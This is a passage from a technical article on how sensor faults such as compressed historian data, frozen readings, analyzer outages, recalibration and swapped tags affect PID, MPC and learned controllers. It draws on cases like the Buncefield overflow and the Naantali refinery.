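| 5 | 2.60 | −0.05 to 0.03 | 0.12 | Store 2.00 from minute 4 |

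The archive now holds a value of 2.00 at minutes 0 and 4. A query for any minute between them returns 2.00, so a complete oscillation is missing from the retrieved data.

Interpolation can also create movement that never happened. The Control Global column describes a team investigating a sudden flow reversal at a large compressor. In the historian data, several flows and temperatures seemed to ramp up or down in the seconds before the event, and the team spent hours looking for the one that moved first. But the historian had sampled the signals only every 10 seconds, and its queries had drawn lines between the stored points. The ramps disappeared when the team requested only the stored points.

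### What compressed records do to training

Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested compression on three uncompressed flow signals from BP plants, each with 1,024 samples taken 10 seconds apart. When they kept one sample in ten, they lost some swings of an oscillation with a cycle of about 20 samples. Compression lowered the variance of the signals and slightly shifted their averages. It also made two linear signals look nonlinear, which could lead an engineer to choose an unnecessarily complicated model.

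Thornhill and colleagues recommend using archived data for such analyses only if the compression factor (original samples per stored sample) is 3 or less, and even then with caution. In a data set from another company, only five of 21 signals met this limit, and the highest factor was 93.8. Engineers can estimate the factor before training a model by counting second differences that are zero, which occur on straight lines because each change between samples equals the previous one. If n of N second differences are zero, the factor is roughly N/(N − n). This estimate is too low if the historian returns data at longer intervals than the original samples.

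Storage has become much cheaper since 2004, but compression remains common. In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) tested the swinging-door method on simulated signals at the oil company Saudi Aramco. They report that compression lowered the standard deviation by 8 per cent and overly aggressive settings hid 35 per cent of brief anomalies.

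Their forecasting results show why a low error on archived data can mislead. Compressing a temperature signal reduced the average error of a linear regression from 0.20 to 0.04. Compression kept only 32 of the signal's 1,000 points, so most of the compressed record was straight lines, which are easy to predict. Each interpolated value also depends on the next stored point, so the model's inputs contain future information that a live controller would not have. On a vibration signal, which kept 331 of its 1,000 points, most models performed about the same or slightly worse after compression.

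Flat stretches from a dead link cause a different problem. Suppose the link carrying the oxygen signal was dead for 20 per cent of a training record, and the air flow varied in the same way throughout. A simple regression of oxygen on air flow then underestimates the effect by 20 per cent, because the recorded oxygen stayed flat during the outage while the air flow changed. An MPC with this model would change the air flow by 25 per cent more than necessary to correct an error. A fault detector trained on the same record may classify a flat oxygen signal as normal.

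The mismatch between archived and live data affects policies too. In the swinging-door example, a policy trained on the archive would receive a constant 2.00 in training but 2.10, 2.00 and 1.90 in operation. If it responds to changes between readings, that part of the archive doesn't determine how strongly it should react to a quick change of 0.1. The mismatch is reversed when a live server uses exception reporting. For the slow ramp, the archive shows a rise of 0.01 every minute, while the live policy receives no change for five minutes and then a step of 0.06.

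### What each controller does with a frozen input

A PID loop with a frozen reading moves its valve to a limit unless the reading equals the setpoint. With an oxygen setpoint of 2.0 mg/L, a reading frozen at 1.9 mg/L, K = 10 per cent per mg/L and Tᵢ = 10 minutes, the error stays at 0.1 mg/L and integral action opens the air valve by 0.1 per cent every minute. A valve that starts at 60 per cent is fully open after 400 minutes. The oxygen in the tank rises throughout, but the frozen reading doesn't show it. If the reading freezes only 0.01 mg/L below the setpoint, the same movement takes almost three days, and operators could easily mistake it for a gradual increase in load.

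If the reading freezes exactly at the setpoint, the valve stays where it is and the loop is open, meaning the process no longer affects the controller. The oxygen level then rises and falls with the load, as in the earlier example of a held air flow.

Stale data is routine with wireless instruments, which may send a reading only every 8 seconds to a loop that runs twice a second. *How to use wireless for control*, by Blevins and Peterson, describes a modified PID from their employer, Emerson, that keeps the integral contribution constant until a new measurement arrives, so the valve stops moving if communication fails instead of drifting to its limit. To prevent this drift, a standard PID needs extra logic that switches it to manual.

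The modified PID must detect when a new measurement arrives. If it relies on timestamps, integral action continues when a sensor sticks but its radio still works, because every message counts as new. Some control systems look for a change in the value instead, which would also stop integral action when a sensor sticks. Blevins and Peterson warn that such systems must not filter the signal before it reaches the controller. A filter's output keeps changing for a while after each message, so the controller could treat those changes as new measurements.

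An MPC that corrects its predictions behaves much like a PID loop, as the heated-vessel example showed.

A memoryless policy whose inputs are all frozen holds a single action. If the policy from the vessel example receives a constant +1 °C, it keeps the valve 2 per cent further closed, and the vessel settles 1 °C too cold. This is safer than a valve moving to its limit, but the policy no longer responds to disturbances. If only one of several inputs freezes, the policy still responds to the others. If all inputs freeze in a policy that outputs changes in valve position, it moves the valve by the same amount at every step until the valve reaches its limit, unless the output at the frozen reading is zero.

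If a policy stores a window of recent readings, the frozen value gradually fills that window. Training data from a simulator with noisy sensors contains no windows of identical values, so the policy's action in this case is largely unconstrained by its training. Compressed data from a plant historian contains many such windows, mostly from steady operation, so a policy trained on it may respond as if the plant were steady. A recurrent network's internal state can also keep changing for a while under a constant input, so the action may shift without new information.

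*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) treats an outdated measurement as partial observability, in which the policy receives the plant's state from τ steps ago. Under a constant delay, the policy can learn to allow for τ. If the link dies, τ grows by one at every step, and the policy needs a timestamp to determine it.

Restoring a data link can also cause problems. During a data failure in Victoria, Australia, in 2023, the software that calculated electricity demand kept using the last target values for the affected generators. AEMO's *Victoria market suspension on 22 April 2023* (2024) describes several sudden 200-megawatt changes in the calculated demand, which probably occurred as data came back intermittently. A policy that responds to changes would react to such a jump as it does to the onset of a bias.

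### The frozen-value test

A program can look for frozen readings by measuring how far the signal has moved:

size of (reading now − reading n scans ago) ≤ tolerance

AVEVA's *Frozen check* uses this comparison with a percentage tolerance. When it finds a frozen value, the software raises an alarm but continues processing the data. The alarm therefore warns people but does not protect a controller that uses the same reading.

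Comparing only two readings can produce false alarms on a moving signal. In the swinging-door example, the readings at minutes 0 and 4 are both 2.00, so a test with n = 4 would report a frozen sensor. The version in the previous section, which compares the highest and lowest readings in the window, would detect a movement of 0.2 and raise no alarm. But both versions fail on the archived data, where the same five minutes are flat. They can also raise false alarms on a live signal with a deadband, or on a well-controlled process with little noise. Engineers should therefore run the test on the raw signal, before any deadband or compression.

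Noise causes the opposite error. A sensing element can stick while the electronics behind it continue to add noise, so the readings vary around a constant average. With the standard deviation of 0.25 mg/L from the wastewater benchmark and a tolerance of 0.05, two such readings fall within the tolerance of each other only about 11 per cent of the time. That figure is the same whether the tank is steady or the sensor is stuck, so the alarm can't distinguish the two cases. A more reliable test needs evidence from elsewhere in the plant that the reading should be changing.

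### The Buncefield overflow

Such evidence could have helped at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in December 2005. No learned controller was involved, and supervisors managed tank filling with a gauge display and alarms. *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), describes how a frozen level reading contributed to one of the country's largest industrial fires.

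Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the level it displayed stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The gauge's three high-level alarms used the same reading, which stayed below their limits. Supervisors usually relied on these alarms, so nothing prompted them to act. A separate high-level switch should have closed the incoming valves automatically, but it did not work because the installers had left off the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position.

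Petrol was overflowing by 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. At the pipeline's earlier flow of 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered the tank in that time, nearly a quarter of its capacity. The vapour cloud exploded just after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire burned for five days.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They didn't record these faults in the defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often they occurred. The control-room screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack.

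Comparing the level with the incoming flow would have exposed the fault, but supervisors had no independent flow reading for this pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, the flow through it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading did not match the filling data.

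## Analyzer outages and substituted values

An analyzer measures composition or quality. It usually needs a sample brought to it, while a level gauge or thermometer sits directly in the process. The sampling equipment gives the analyzer more ways to fail. Its reading is also hard to do without, because it shows whether the product meets its specification.

### Why analyzers fail more often

A sample handling system carries the sample to the analyzer. One common analyzer is the gas chromatograph, which separates a gas mixture and measures its components. According to Chemical Processing's *Minimize Gas Chromatograph Downtime*, its sample handling system must take a representative sample, remove particles and liquid, and keep the pressure within limits, usually 70 to 140 kilopascals. This work accounts for most of the physical maintenance. On its *Process Analyzers* page, Swagelok, a supplier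 of sampling equipment, repeats a trade saying that sampling causes 80 per cent of analyzer downtime. The figure dates from 1986, and Swagelok calls it lore.

Nichols's *PAT System Reliability* describes a typical service call. An operator notices that an analyzer reading has been flat for several minutes, although the process normally varies. A technician finds catalyst particles and tar in a needle valve of the sampling system, replaces the valve and the tubing on either side, and waits several minutes for the sample flow to recover. During such a blockage, the analyzer may be working correctly but measuring an old sample. Unless the sample line has a flow alarm, the reading can keep its "good" quality status.

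Nichols also reprints maintenance figures from 1971. A gas chromatograph needed about 145 hours of work a year, a boiling-point analyzer 80, and a pH analyzer 29. Nichols advises plants to collect their own figures, since a dirty sample can increase the work considerably.

Even a working analyzer goes out of service for calibration. *Operation and Maintenance of Environmentally Critical Process Analyzers* describes rules that require daily, quarterly and yearly checks. During a check, an analyzer may measure a reference gas of known composition. If nobody holds or flags the signal, the controller receives the composition of the reference gas as if it were the product's.

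Delay makes all these faults harder to notice. The sample has to travel to the analyzer, and the analysis takes time. If the total delay is 40 minutes, a flat reading 30 minutes after a valve move is normal.

### The Naantali refinery

*Data-Based, Fault-Tolerant Model Predictive Control of a Complex Industrial Dearomatization Process* (Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela, 2011) studies a unit that removes aromatic compounds from solvents at the Naantali refinery in Finland. Its MPC controls the product's flashpoint, the lowest temperature at which the vapour above the liquid can ignite. For the heavy grade in the study, the flashpoint must be at least 79.8 °C. Product below the limit has to be mixed with product of higher quality than necessary, while a flashpoint far above the limit means that saleable product goes back for reprocessing.

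In an earlier examination of the unit's process diary and history, nearly 70 per cent of one year's faults concerned analyzers. Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela then counted the faults that needed maintenance work between September 2008 and September 2009. Analyzers accounted for 42 per cent, other measurements for 42 per cent and control valves for 16 per cent. The two counts used different records, so the lower share doesn't prove that the analyzers had improved. Process units normally have many more flow, temperature and pressure instruments than analyzers, so even 42 per cent implies a much higher fault rate per instrument for analyzers.

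Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela also compared the flashpoint analyzer with laboratory results. In 6 per cent of cases the two differed by more than 2.8 °C, the repeatability of the laboratory test. Half of these errors led to product below specification and half to unnecessarily high quality. They treat every such difference as an analyzer fault, which may be too strict. By the usual definition, two tests of the same sample under the same conditions differ by more than the repeatability about one time in twenty, so ordinary scatter could explain part of the 6 per cent. But the count leaves out smaller errors, and a lasting error of 1 or 2 °C is enough to put a product off specification when the plant runs close to the limit.

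#### Blending from the reading to an estimate

Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela designed a layer that replaces a faulty reading before it reaches the MPC. A linear model, fitted to process data by a method called partial least squares, estimates the flashpoint from flows, temperatures, pressure and earlier flashpoint readings. If the typical difference between estimate and reading exceeds a threshold, a counter c rises by one at each step. It falls by one at each step without a detected fault. The counter sets a blending factor L between 0 and 1:

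L = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

value sent to the MPC = reading − L × (reading − estimate)

Suppose the analyzer reads 85 °C and the estimate is 81 °C. At L = 0 the MPC receives 85, at L = 0.5 it receives 83, and at L = 1 it receives only the estimate. A brief false alarm therefore has little effect, and a real fault doesn't cause a sudden jump at the changeover. However, the MPC keeps acting partly on the faulty reading until L reaches 1.

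They tested the layer on a detailed simulator of the unit, starting with the flashpoint 1 °C above its limit. In the first test, the analyzer read 5 per cent too high, about 4 °C, for 90 minutes. Without the layer, the MPC lowered the true flashpoint to compensate, and the product was off specification for 90 minutes. The layer detected the fault after 3 minutes and cut the time off specification to 10 minutes. In the second test, the error grew gradually to 5 per cent over 90 minutes. The layer took 19 minutes to detect it, but the time off specification fell from 90 minutes to zero because the error was still small when the blending began.

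A drift of 4 °C in 90 minutes is very fast, whereas the same drift spread over a month changes the reading by less than 0.01 °C an hour. The model uses earlier readings from the same analyzer, so its estimate can follow such a slow drift unless those readings are corrected first. The ammonium detector described earlier avoided this problem by using its own past predictions. The success in the second test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle slow fouling.

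Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela estimate that the complete system, which also handles faults in other sensors and in valves, could save at most USD 143,000 a year on this one grade. More than 90 per cent of the saving comes from handling analyzer faults. Installation would cost USD 50,000 to 100,000, so the system would pay for itself in four to eight months. The calculation assumes that correcting the flashpoint by 1 °C reduces output by 2 tonnes an hour, at a loss of USD 100 a tonne. The maximum saving corresponds to about 715 hours of such correction a year. If ordinary test scatter caused some of the differences from the laboratory results, the real saving would be smaller.

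### An outage in an MPC

When an analyzer stops sending values, an MPC can continue for a while on its model alone. Wojsznis, Blevins and colleagues (2016), in *Model Predictive Control Using Wireless Process Signals*, a patent application from an Emerson company, give a rule for measurements that arrive less often than the controller runs. In each cycle the controller updates its prediction in up to three steps:

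1. Shift the previous prediction by one cycle, so that it lines up with the present.
2. Add the expected effect of the latest valve moves and measured disturbances.
3. If a new measurement has arrived, add the prediction correction d (measurement minus predicted value).

When there is no new measurement, the controller skips the third step. The last correction still applies because each prediction builds on the one before. In designs that calculate each prediction from scratch, the controller can store the last correction d and reuse it.

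Suppose the flashpoint analyzer stops at noon, when the true value and the prediction are both 81.0 °C. Over the next hour, a change in the feed's composition lowers the true flashpoint by 1.5 °C. The plant doesn't measure that composition, so the prediction stays at 81.0 °C and the MPC doesn't correct for the drop. If the feed flow also changes, the MPC can still respond, because it measures the flow and has a model of its effect. Prediction without correction is therefore better than holding the valves in place, but the error can grow for as long as the outage lasts.

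The controller therefore needs a time limit on substituted values. Wojsznis and colleagues describe earlier MPC designs that used a simulated value for a set period after a measurement turned bad, then switched to manual or local control. Other designs drop the variable, or shed altogether if an engineer has marked it as critical. The patent application adds a status called "constant", which means no new value has arrived but nothing is wrong. This keeps an MPC from shedding between the normal results of a slow instrument. An engineer still has to limit how long the status can last, or the controller will treat a failed analyzer as a slow one.

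When the analyzer returns at one o'clock, it reads 79.5 °C where the MPC had predicted 81.0 °C, so the MPC lowers its whole prediction by 1.5 °C in one cycle. If the analyzer had been working and giving a new value every minute, the MPC would have corrected for the same disturbance in steps of about 0.025 °C. Wojsznis and colleagues acknowledge that less frequent corrections tend to be larger and can cause bumps in the process. Their examples have gaps of only 8 and 16 seconds, whereas an analyzer can be out for hours.

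An engineer can soften the step by applying a fifth of the difference in each cycle, or by limiting the size of valve moves. If a sample takes 20 minutes to reach the analyzer and produce a result, the controller should compare the 1:00 reading with the prediction for 12:40. The first reading after a repair may come from old material in the sample line, so the technician should let the line flush before returning the analyzer to control.

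### The same outage in a learned controller

A learned policy usually has no separate prediction to fall back on, so its input code has to supply a number. The common choices are the last good value, a fixed default and an estimate from a soft sensor.

In this invented example, flashpoints are given as deviations from the target. The policy adds 2 per cent steam for each degree below the target, and each 1 per cent of steam eventually raises the flashpoint by 0.5 °C. The flashpoint starts at −1 °C, with the policy adding 2 per cent steam to counter a disturbance that would lower the flashpoint by 2 °C without control. The analyzer then fails, and the disturbance doubles to 4 °C. The table shows where the process settles and how far the policy's input jumps when the analyzer returns.

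| Input to the policy | Input value (°C) | Extra steam | True flashpoint (°C) | Jump on return (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working analyzer | −2.0 | 4% | −2.0 | none |
| Last good value | −1.0 | 2% | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Default equal to the target | 0.0 | 0% | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Soft sensor that reads 0.5 °C high | −1.75 | 3.5% | −2.25 | −0.5 |

When the code substitutes the last good value, the policy keeps the steam it had already added but can't respond to the second half of the disturbance. The default is worse because the policy also removes the extra steam as soon as the outage begins. If the default had been 2 °C below the target, the result would have matched that of a working analyzer, but only by luck. The soft sensor does well here because its error is small and it follows the disturbance.

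The policy's action also bumps when the analyzer returns. If the last good value was substituted during the outage, the input falls from −1 to −3 °C and the policy immediately raises the extra steam from 2 to 6 per cent, although it will eventually need only 4. If the default was substituted, the extra steam jumps from 0 to 8 per cent. A policy that responds to changes between readings would react even more strongly. Blending the input back over several steps, as in the Naantali design, would reduce the bump.

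#### Evidence on substitutes

The clearest comparison of substitutes comes from a nuclear fusion study of prediction, not control. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, trained four kinds of model to predict the electric current in a fusion device from 150 milliseconds of sensor data. When half the values went missing at random, replacing them with zeros raised one recurrent network's error by 57 per cent. Using the last valid value instead almost eliminated the increase.

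An analyzer outage is more like Gupta's second test, which removed the newest part of the data. When zeros replaced the missing data, the recurrent network's error rose by 212 per cent. Repeating the last valid value almost eliminated the increase when only the final tenth of the data was missing, but helped little with longer gaps. Old values contain no information about what has happened since they were measured. When half the data was missing, filling the gap with the training average was worse than using zeros.

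Gupta also tested whether the predictions could trigger an alarm before the plasma collapsed. The recurrent network gave a warning in 26 of 50 experiments with complete data, in none when zeros replaced the final quarter of the data, and in all 50 when averages replaced it. Gupta presents the rise from 0 to 50 as a recovery, although 50 is well above the 26 warnings with complete data. All 50 experiments ended in collapse, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a substitute that always triggered the alarm would also have produced 50 warnings.

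A learned model can still work after losing several sensors for longer. In *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, the longest outage removed four measurements for the last 360 steps before the forecast began. The error rose by 6.3 per cent for ammonium and 9.6 per cent for nitrate. The paper still advises less confidence in forecasts after such an outage. As in Gupta's test, no controller acted on the results.

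#### A substitute without a flag

A policy that receives −1.0 °C returns the same action whether the analyzer measured that value a minute ago, the input code has held it for three hours, or a soft sensor calculated it. Like the quality status, a flag or the age of the value helps only if the policy receives it as an input and the training data include outages. Engineers often remove such data. Lawrence and colleagues report that people building soft sensors usually delete samples with missing values.

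The input-checking layer can also use the flag to limit the size of moves, keep the product further from its specification limit and return control to the DCS after a set time. An unflagged substitute can enter the historian as an ordinary measurement and become training data for the next model. A soft-sensor estimate is especially hard to recognise in the historian because it moves like a real signal and passes the frozen-value test.

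### When the backup copies the analyzer

A soft sensor is a useful substitute for an analyzer only if the two make different errors. Often they make the same errors, because engineers trained the soft sensor on the analyzer's readings. If those readings were biased, the soft sensor reproduces the bias, so the two agree closely and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

Regular correction creates the same problem after training. Zhai and Shardt, in *Performance-Based Plant-Model-Mismatch Detection in Soft-Sensor Control Loops*, describe a common design that adds a bias term to the model's output to keep the estimate close to the measured value. A simple version of the update is

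new bias term = old bias term + w × (analyzer reading − estimate)

where w sets the speed of correction. Suppose the true flashpoint and the model's output are both 81.0 °C, but the analyzer has drifted to 84.0. With w = 0.7, one of the settings that Zhai and Shardt simulated, the estimate rises to 83.1 after one update and 83.9 after three. If the analyzer then fails completely, the substitute takes over with nearly all of its error.

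A plugged sample line can corrupt the backup soft sensor's estimate even if the analyzer was accurate before the fault. Suppose the analyzer's reading sticks at 81.0 while the true flashpoint falls to 79.5, and the soft sensor correctly tracks the fall. If the software keeps correcting the soft sensor with the stuck reading, the estimate rises back to about 80.9 after two steps. The software should therefore stop these corrections as soon as the analyzer's value is bad, old or suspiciously constant.

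Laboratory samples can be used to correct the estimate during an outage because they don't depend on the analyzer. According to Lawrence and colleagues, correcting a soft sensor towards laboratory data is a popular form of maintenance, but plants typically take a quality sample only once per eight-hour shift or once a day. Each result also contains test error. With w = 1, a laboratory error of 2 °C would stay in the estimate until the next sample. A smaller w reduces this effect but corrects real errors in the estimate more slowly.

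### How soft sensors degrade

Even with accurate training data, a soft sensor loses accuracy when the process or the sensor's input instruments change. Lawrence and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the soft sensors in the research literature adapt to new data. *Improving Soft Sensor Reliability in the Mining Industry Using Incremental Learning* (Mota, Matos and colleagues, 2025) tested models that estimate ore flow through a crushing circuit. Models that kept learning from new plant data stayed more accurate over the long term than models trained once. Mota and colleagues also note that retraining by hand is often impractical in industry.

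The gain from updating can be modest. In a test with a drifting flow sensor for heavy naphtha, an oil product, *Staying Alive* (2025) reports an error of 0.200 for a neural network without maintenance, about 0.170 with retraining, and 0.165 with gradual updating.

Updating the model is also the wrong response to some faults. *An embedded KPI-based advisory framework for monitoring and diagnosis* describes a tool that tries to distinguish process faults from faults in the soft sensor's model. On a simulated distillation column, it advised making no change after short disturbances, investigating the plant during a long process fault, and retraining only when the model was at fault.

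Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, trained seven kinds of model to estimate the concentration of solids leaving a thickener, a settling tank for mining waste, using only data from normal operation. They then introduced changes that barely showed in the input signals, such as a failure to dose a settling chemical correctly. All seven models had almost the same error, between 22.8 and 24.4 on the paper's scale. For one recurrent network, the error rose about 850-fold from 0.027 in normal operation. More powerful models did no better because the inputs contained too little information about the change.

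Faults in the input sensors, such as a biased pressure reading, did less damage and affected the models differently. The recurrent network's error rose to 2.3, while the error of a model built from decision trees stayed at 0.05. These results may not hold in another plant, because they depend on which inputs each model relies on.

Zong and colleagues proposed a correction layer that leaves the original model unchanged. A language model uses maintenance records and shift logs to infer what has probably changed, and the layer combines this inference with process signals and delayed measurements of the true concentration. The layer lowered the recurrent network's error under hidden changes from 23.0 to 18.3. Without the language model's inference, the error was 18.5, so almost all of the improvement came from the signals and delayed measurements.

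The layer also shrinks its corrections when the evidence is uncertain or the new conditions are unfamiliar. Removing this shrinkage lowered the error under hidden changes to 5.3, but raised the error under changes visible in the inputs from 0.55 to 0.73 because the layer overcorrected. An engineer might still prefer to keep the shrinkage in a control loop, because the controller would turn each excessive correction into a real change in the process.

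## Recalibration, instrument replacement and remapped tags

Recalibrating a sensor can make a learned controller worse. If the sensor was wrong throughout training, the controller learned to compensate for the error, and it keeps compensating after a technician corrects the sensor. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe the same problem in Google's software. They warn that a model using a miscalibrated input has probably fitted the miscalibration, so silently correcting the input has sudden consequences.

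### A pH probe that read 0.3 low

Suppose a plant neutralises acidic wastewater with caustic soda, and its pH probe read 0.3 too low during the months when the training data was collected. The operators had found by trial that the next treatment stage worked best when the display showed 7.0, so they made that the setpoint. The true pH at that setpoint was 7.3. The pH scale is logarithmic, so an error of 0.3 means a twofold error in acidity. When a technician recalibrates the probe, the reading jumps from 7.0 to 7.3 although the water hasn't changed.

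After a pH sensor that read 0.3 low is recalibrated, a PID loop cuts the caustic until the reading returns to 7.0. The true pH now equals the setpoint, but the next stage worked best at 7.3, so the operators have to raise the setpoint to 7.3 on the day of the recalibration. Alarm limits chosen by experience also have to rise by 0.3, because a high alarm at 7.5 used to sound at a true pH of 7.8.

An MPC also moves the true pH to 7.0. If its model predicts pH from past caustic doses and was built from the same records, the prediction correction d is zero before the recalibration and steps to +0.3 afterwards. An engineer with the maintenance log can easily match this step to the technician's visit.

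A learned policy responds to the step in the pH reading as if the process had changed. Suppose it closes the caustic valve by 40 per cent for each pH unit above 7.0, and each 1 per cent of valve opening eventually raises the pH by 0.1. The loop gain is then 4. The policy immediately closes the valve by 12 per cent, as it would if the incoming water had become less acidic. The true pH settles at 7.06.

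| Controller | True pH before | True pH after | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, setpoint 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 | Lower caustic dose |
| PID, setpoint raised to 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | None once the setpoint has changed |
| MPC, setpoint 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 | d steps from 0 to +0.3 |
| Policy | 7.3 | 7.06 | Valve closes by 12%, then partly reopens |
| Policy with 0.3 subtracted from its input | 7.3 | 7.3 | None |

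Whether the recalibration does harm depends on the reward used in training. If the reward came from laboratory results for the treated water, the policy learned that a probe reading of 7.0 goes with good results, and the recalibration moves the water away from the pH that produced them. If the reward came from the probe reading and the intended target was a true pH of 7.0, the water was 0.3 too alkaline before the recalibration, which corrects the error.

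A real network could react more strongly than this simple policy. During training, a reading of 7.3 may have occurred only when alkaline cleaning water reached the tank, and a policy fitted to those episodes might cut the caustic much further.

### The calibration jump in a cooling plant

The best-documented case of such a jump in the field comes from BCOOLER, the learned controller for commercial cooling plants. Luo and colleagues compared the water temperature at each chiller's outlet with the temperature in the common supply pipe, using only periods when a single chiller was running. The two should then agree, apart from small differences due to the sensors' positions, but they didn't always. One chart shows a large jump when someone calibrated the chillers' sensors.

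The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F to hold the main sensor at its limit of 45°F. If a technician had lowered the chiller's reading by 2°F and BCOOLER had kept choosing 47°F, the main sensor would have shown 47°F, above its limit. Luo and colleagues don't report what BCOOLER did after the calibration.

BCOOLER was retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so it could adapt, but old data would have slowed the adaptation. If the 2°F difference had lasted 60 days before the calibration, the average difference in the training data would still have been 1.5°F twenty days after it. A network that receives both temperatures could adapt faster by using their current difference, if that difference had varied enough in the training data for the network to learn its meaning.

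The team also tested each new model before putting it into service, and came to decide mainly by checking how the model's predictions responded to actions. One check measured how much predicted energy use changed when the chiller's setpoint moved by 0.5°F. Such checks are well suited to detecting models whose predictions don't depend on the actions, a problem the team had encountered. They can miss a calibration error, because a constant sensor offset may not change the predicted response to a small move.

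Cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger causes a jump in the data similar to the one from a recalibration, because the chiller's efficiency rises at once. The controller should look for a new best operating point after a cleaning, but after a recalibration the best water temperature is the same and only the setpoint sent to the chiller should change.

### Keeping the old scale for the old model

The simplest remedy for the pH policy is to subtract 0.3 from the corrected reading before the policy receives it, while operators and alarms use the corrected value. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend that software use a fixed, versioned copy of a signal until engineers have vetted the new version. They note that keeping several versions takes effort and that an old version can become outdated.

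A single offset is enough only if the error was constant. Suppose a plant runs an old and a new probe side by side, and the new one reads 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 when the old one reads 5.8, 6.7 and 7.6. The conversion is then

old reading = 0.4 + 0.9 × new reading

Subtracting 0.3 from the new probe's readings would be right at pH 7 but wrong by 0.1 at pH 6 and pH 8. Chemists call this kind of conversion between instruments calibration transfer. It needs readings over a wide range, which a well-controlled tank doesn't provide, so the technician has to test both probes in reference solutions. If the old probe drifted during training, no single formula reproduces its readings, and it is better to correct the old records and retrain the controller.

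Several methods estimate a correction from the data. In *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning*, Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues (2026) tested one on simulated particle detectors whose parts had moved or aged. The method applies a simple physical correction to the changed data, such as dividing each cell's energy reading by an unknown ageing coefficient. A neural network measures how far the corrected data differ from data from the healthy detector, and training adjusts the coefficients to reduce that difference. The method doesn't need true values for individual events. The estimated coefficients correlated with the true ones, but the results got worse as the noise between channels increased.

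This approach assumes that the physical quantities have the same distribution in both data sets. Feedback control breaks that assumption by keeping the pH reading around 7.0 before and after the probe drifts, so matching the two distributions would produce no correction. Including the caustic dose would reveal a difference, but a lasting change in the wastewater would then look like a sensor error.

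Reference measurements avoid this ambiguity. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on small devices, describes a pressure sensor that learns its compensation from occasional reference measurements during operation. *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) proposes sharing scarce reference data among sensors in several locations. A treatment plant could use its laboratory samples as reference data.

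### Other abrupt changes

Replacing an instrument or editing the plant's software can change a learned controller's inputs just as suddenly. The table shows which ordinary checks would catch each change. A tag is the name under which the DCS stores a measurement. The check in the last column predicts each reading from other measurements and measures the size of the error. Checking only a correlation coefficient is weaker, because adding a constant to a signal or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged.

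| Change | Range check | Status flag | Comparison with other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration after a small bias | No | Only during the work, if the instrument reports it | Yes, if the step exceeds the usual scatter |
| New transmitter with a different range | Only if the reading becomes implausible | No | Usually |
| Slower or faster instrument | No | No | Only if it tests time delays |
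| Noisier or quieter instrument | No | No | Only if it tests the size of fluctuations |
| Changed units or scaling | Often for temperature, less often for flow | No | Usually |
| Moved sampling point | Rarely | No | Often, but it may look like a process change |
| Two swapped tags | Only if their normal ranges differ | No | Yes, unless the two readings behave alike |
| Tag pointed at another instrument | Only if the normal ranges differ | No, if the other instrument is healthy | Yes, unless the two readings behave alike |
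| Reordered model inputs | Only if it runs after the reordering | No | Only if it runs after the reordering |

#### Units, response time and noise

A temperature of 60 °C becomes 140 when someone switches the transmitter to Fahrenheit, and a range check with an upper limit of 100 rejects it. A flow of 36 cubic metres an hour becomes 10 when the unit changes to litres per second, and 10 is a plausible reading in either unit. If the training flows averaged 36 with a standard deviation of 10, the network receives a value 2.6 standard deviations below average and responds as if the flow had dropped sharply. Clipping can make unit errors harder to notice. If the input code limits temperature to 80, the Fahrenheit reading becomes a steady 80 and looks like a frozen sensor.

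A replacement probe can be accurate in a steady tank and still change the controller's behaviour. When the pH rises by 0.02 a minute, a probe with a time constant of 1 minute lags the true value by 0.02, and one with a time constant of 5 minutes lags it by 0.10. A policy trained with the faster probe responds late when the slower one is installed, and a strongly tuned policy may start to oscillate. Noise most affects policies that respond to changes between readings, because a noisier probe keeps the valve moving. A much less noisy probe may trip a frozen-value check that engineers set for the old one.

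#### Moved sensors and swapped tags

Moving a sampling point changes the delay and the relation between the reading and the rest of the process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) reports that policies trained with one sensor layout typically perform poorly with a shifted one. In simulations with eight sensors, a policy that was trained on varied layouts and took the sensor positions as input performed much better under small random shifts. To use this method, a plant would need a simulator or data from several sampling points.

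Swapped tags can turn correct feedback into an unstable loop. Suppose two aeration tanks each have an oxygen controller with integral action and a setpoint of 2.0 mg/L, and someone swaps the two oxygen tags. If tank 1 falls to 1.9, the controller for tank 2 receives that reading and adds air to tank 2. The oxygen in tank 2 rises above 2.0, so the controller for tank 1 cuts the air to tank 1, which needed more. The difference grows until one air valve is fully open or the other is closed. Both tags show plausible values and a good status throughout. An operator can find the swap within minutes by moving one valve slightly and watching which reading responds.

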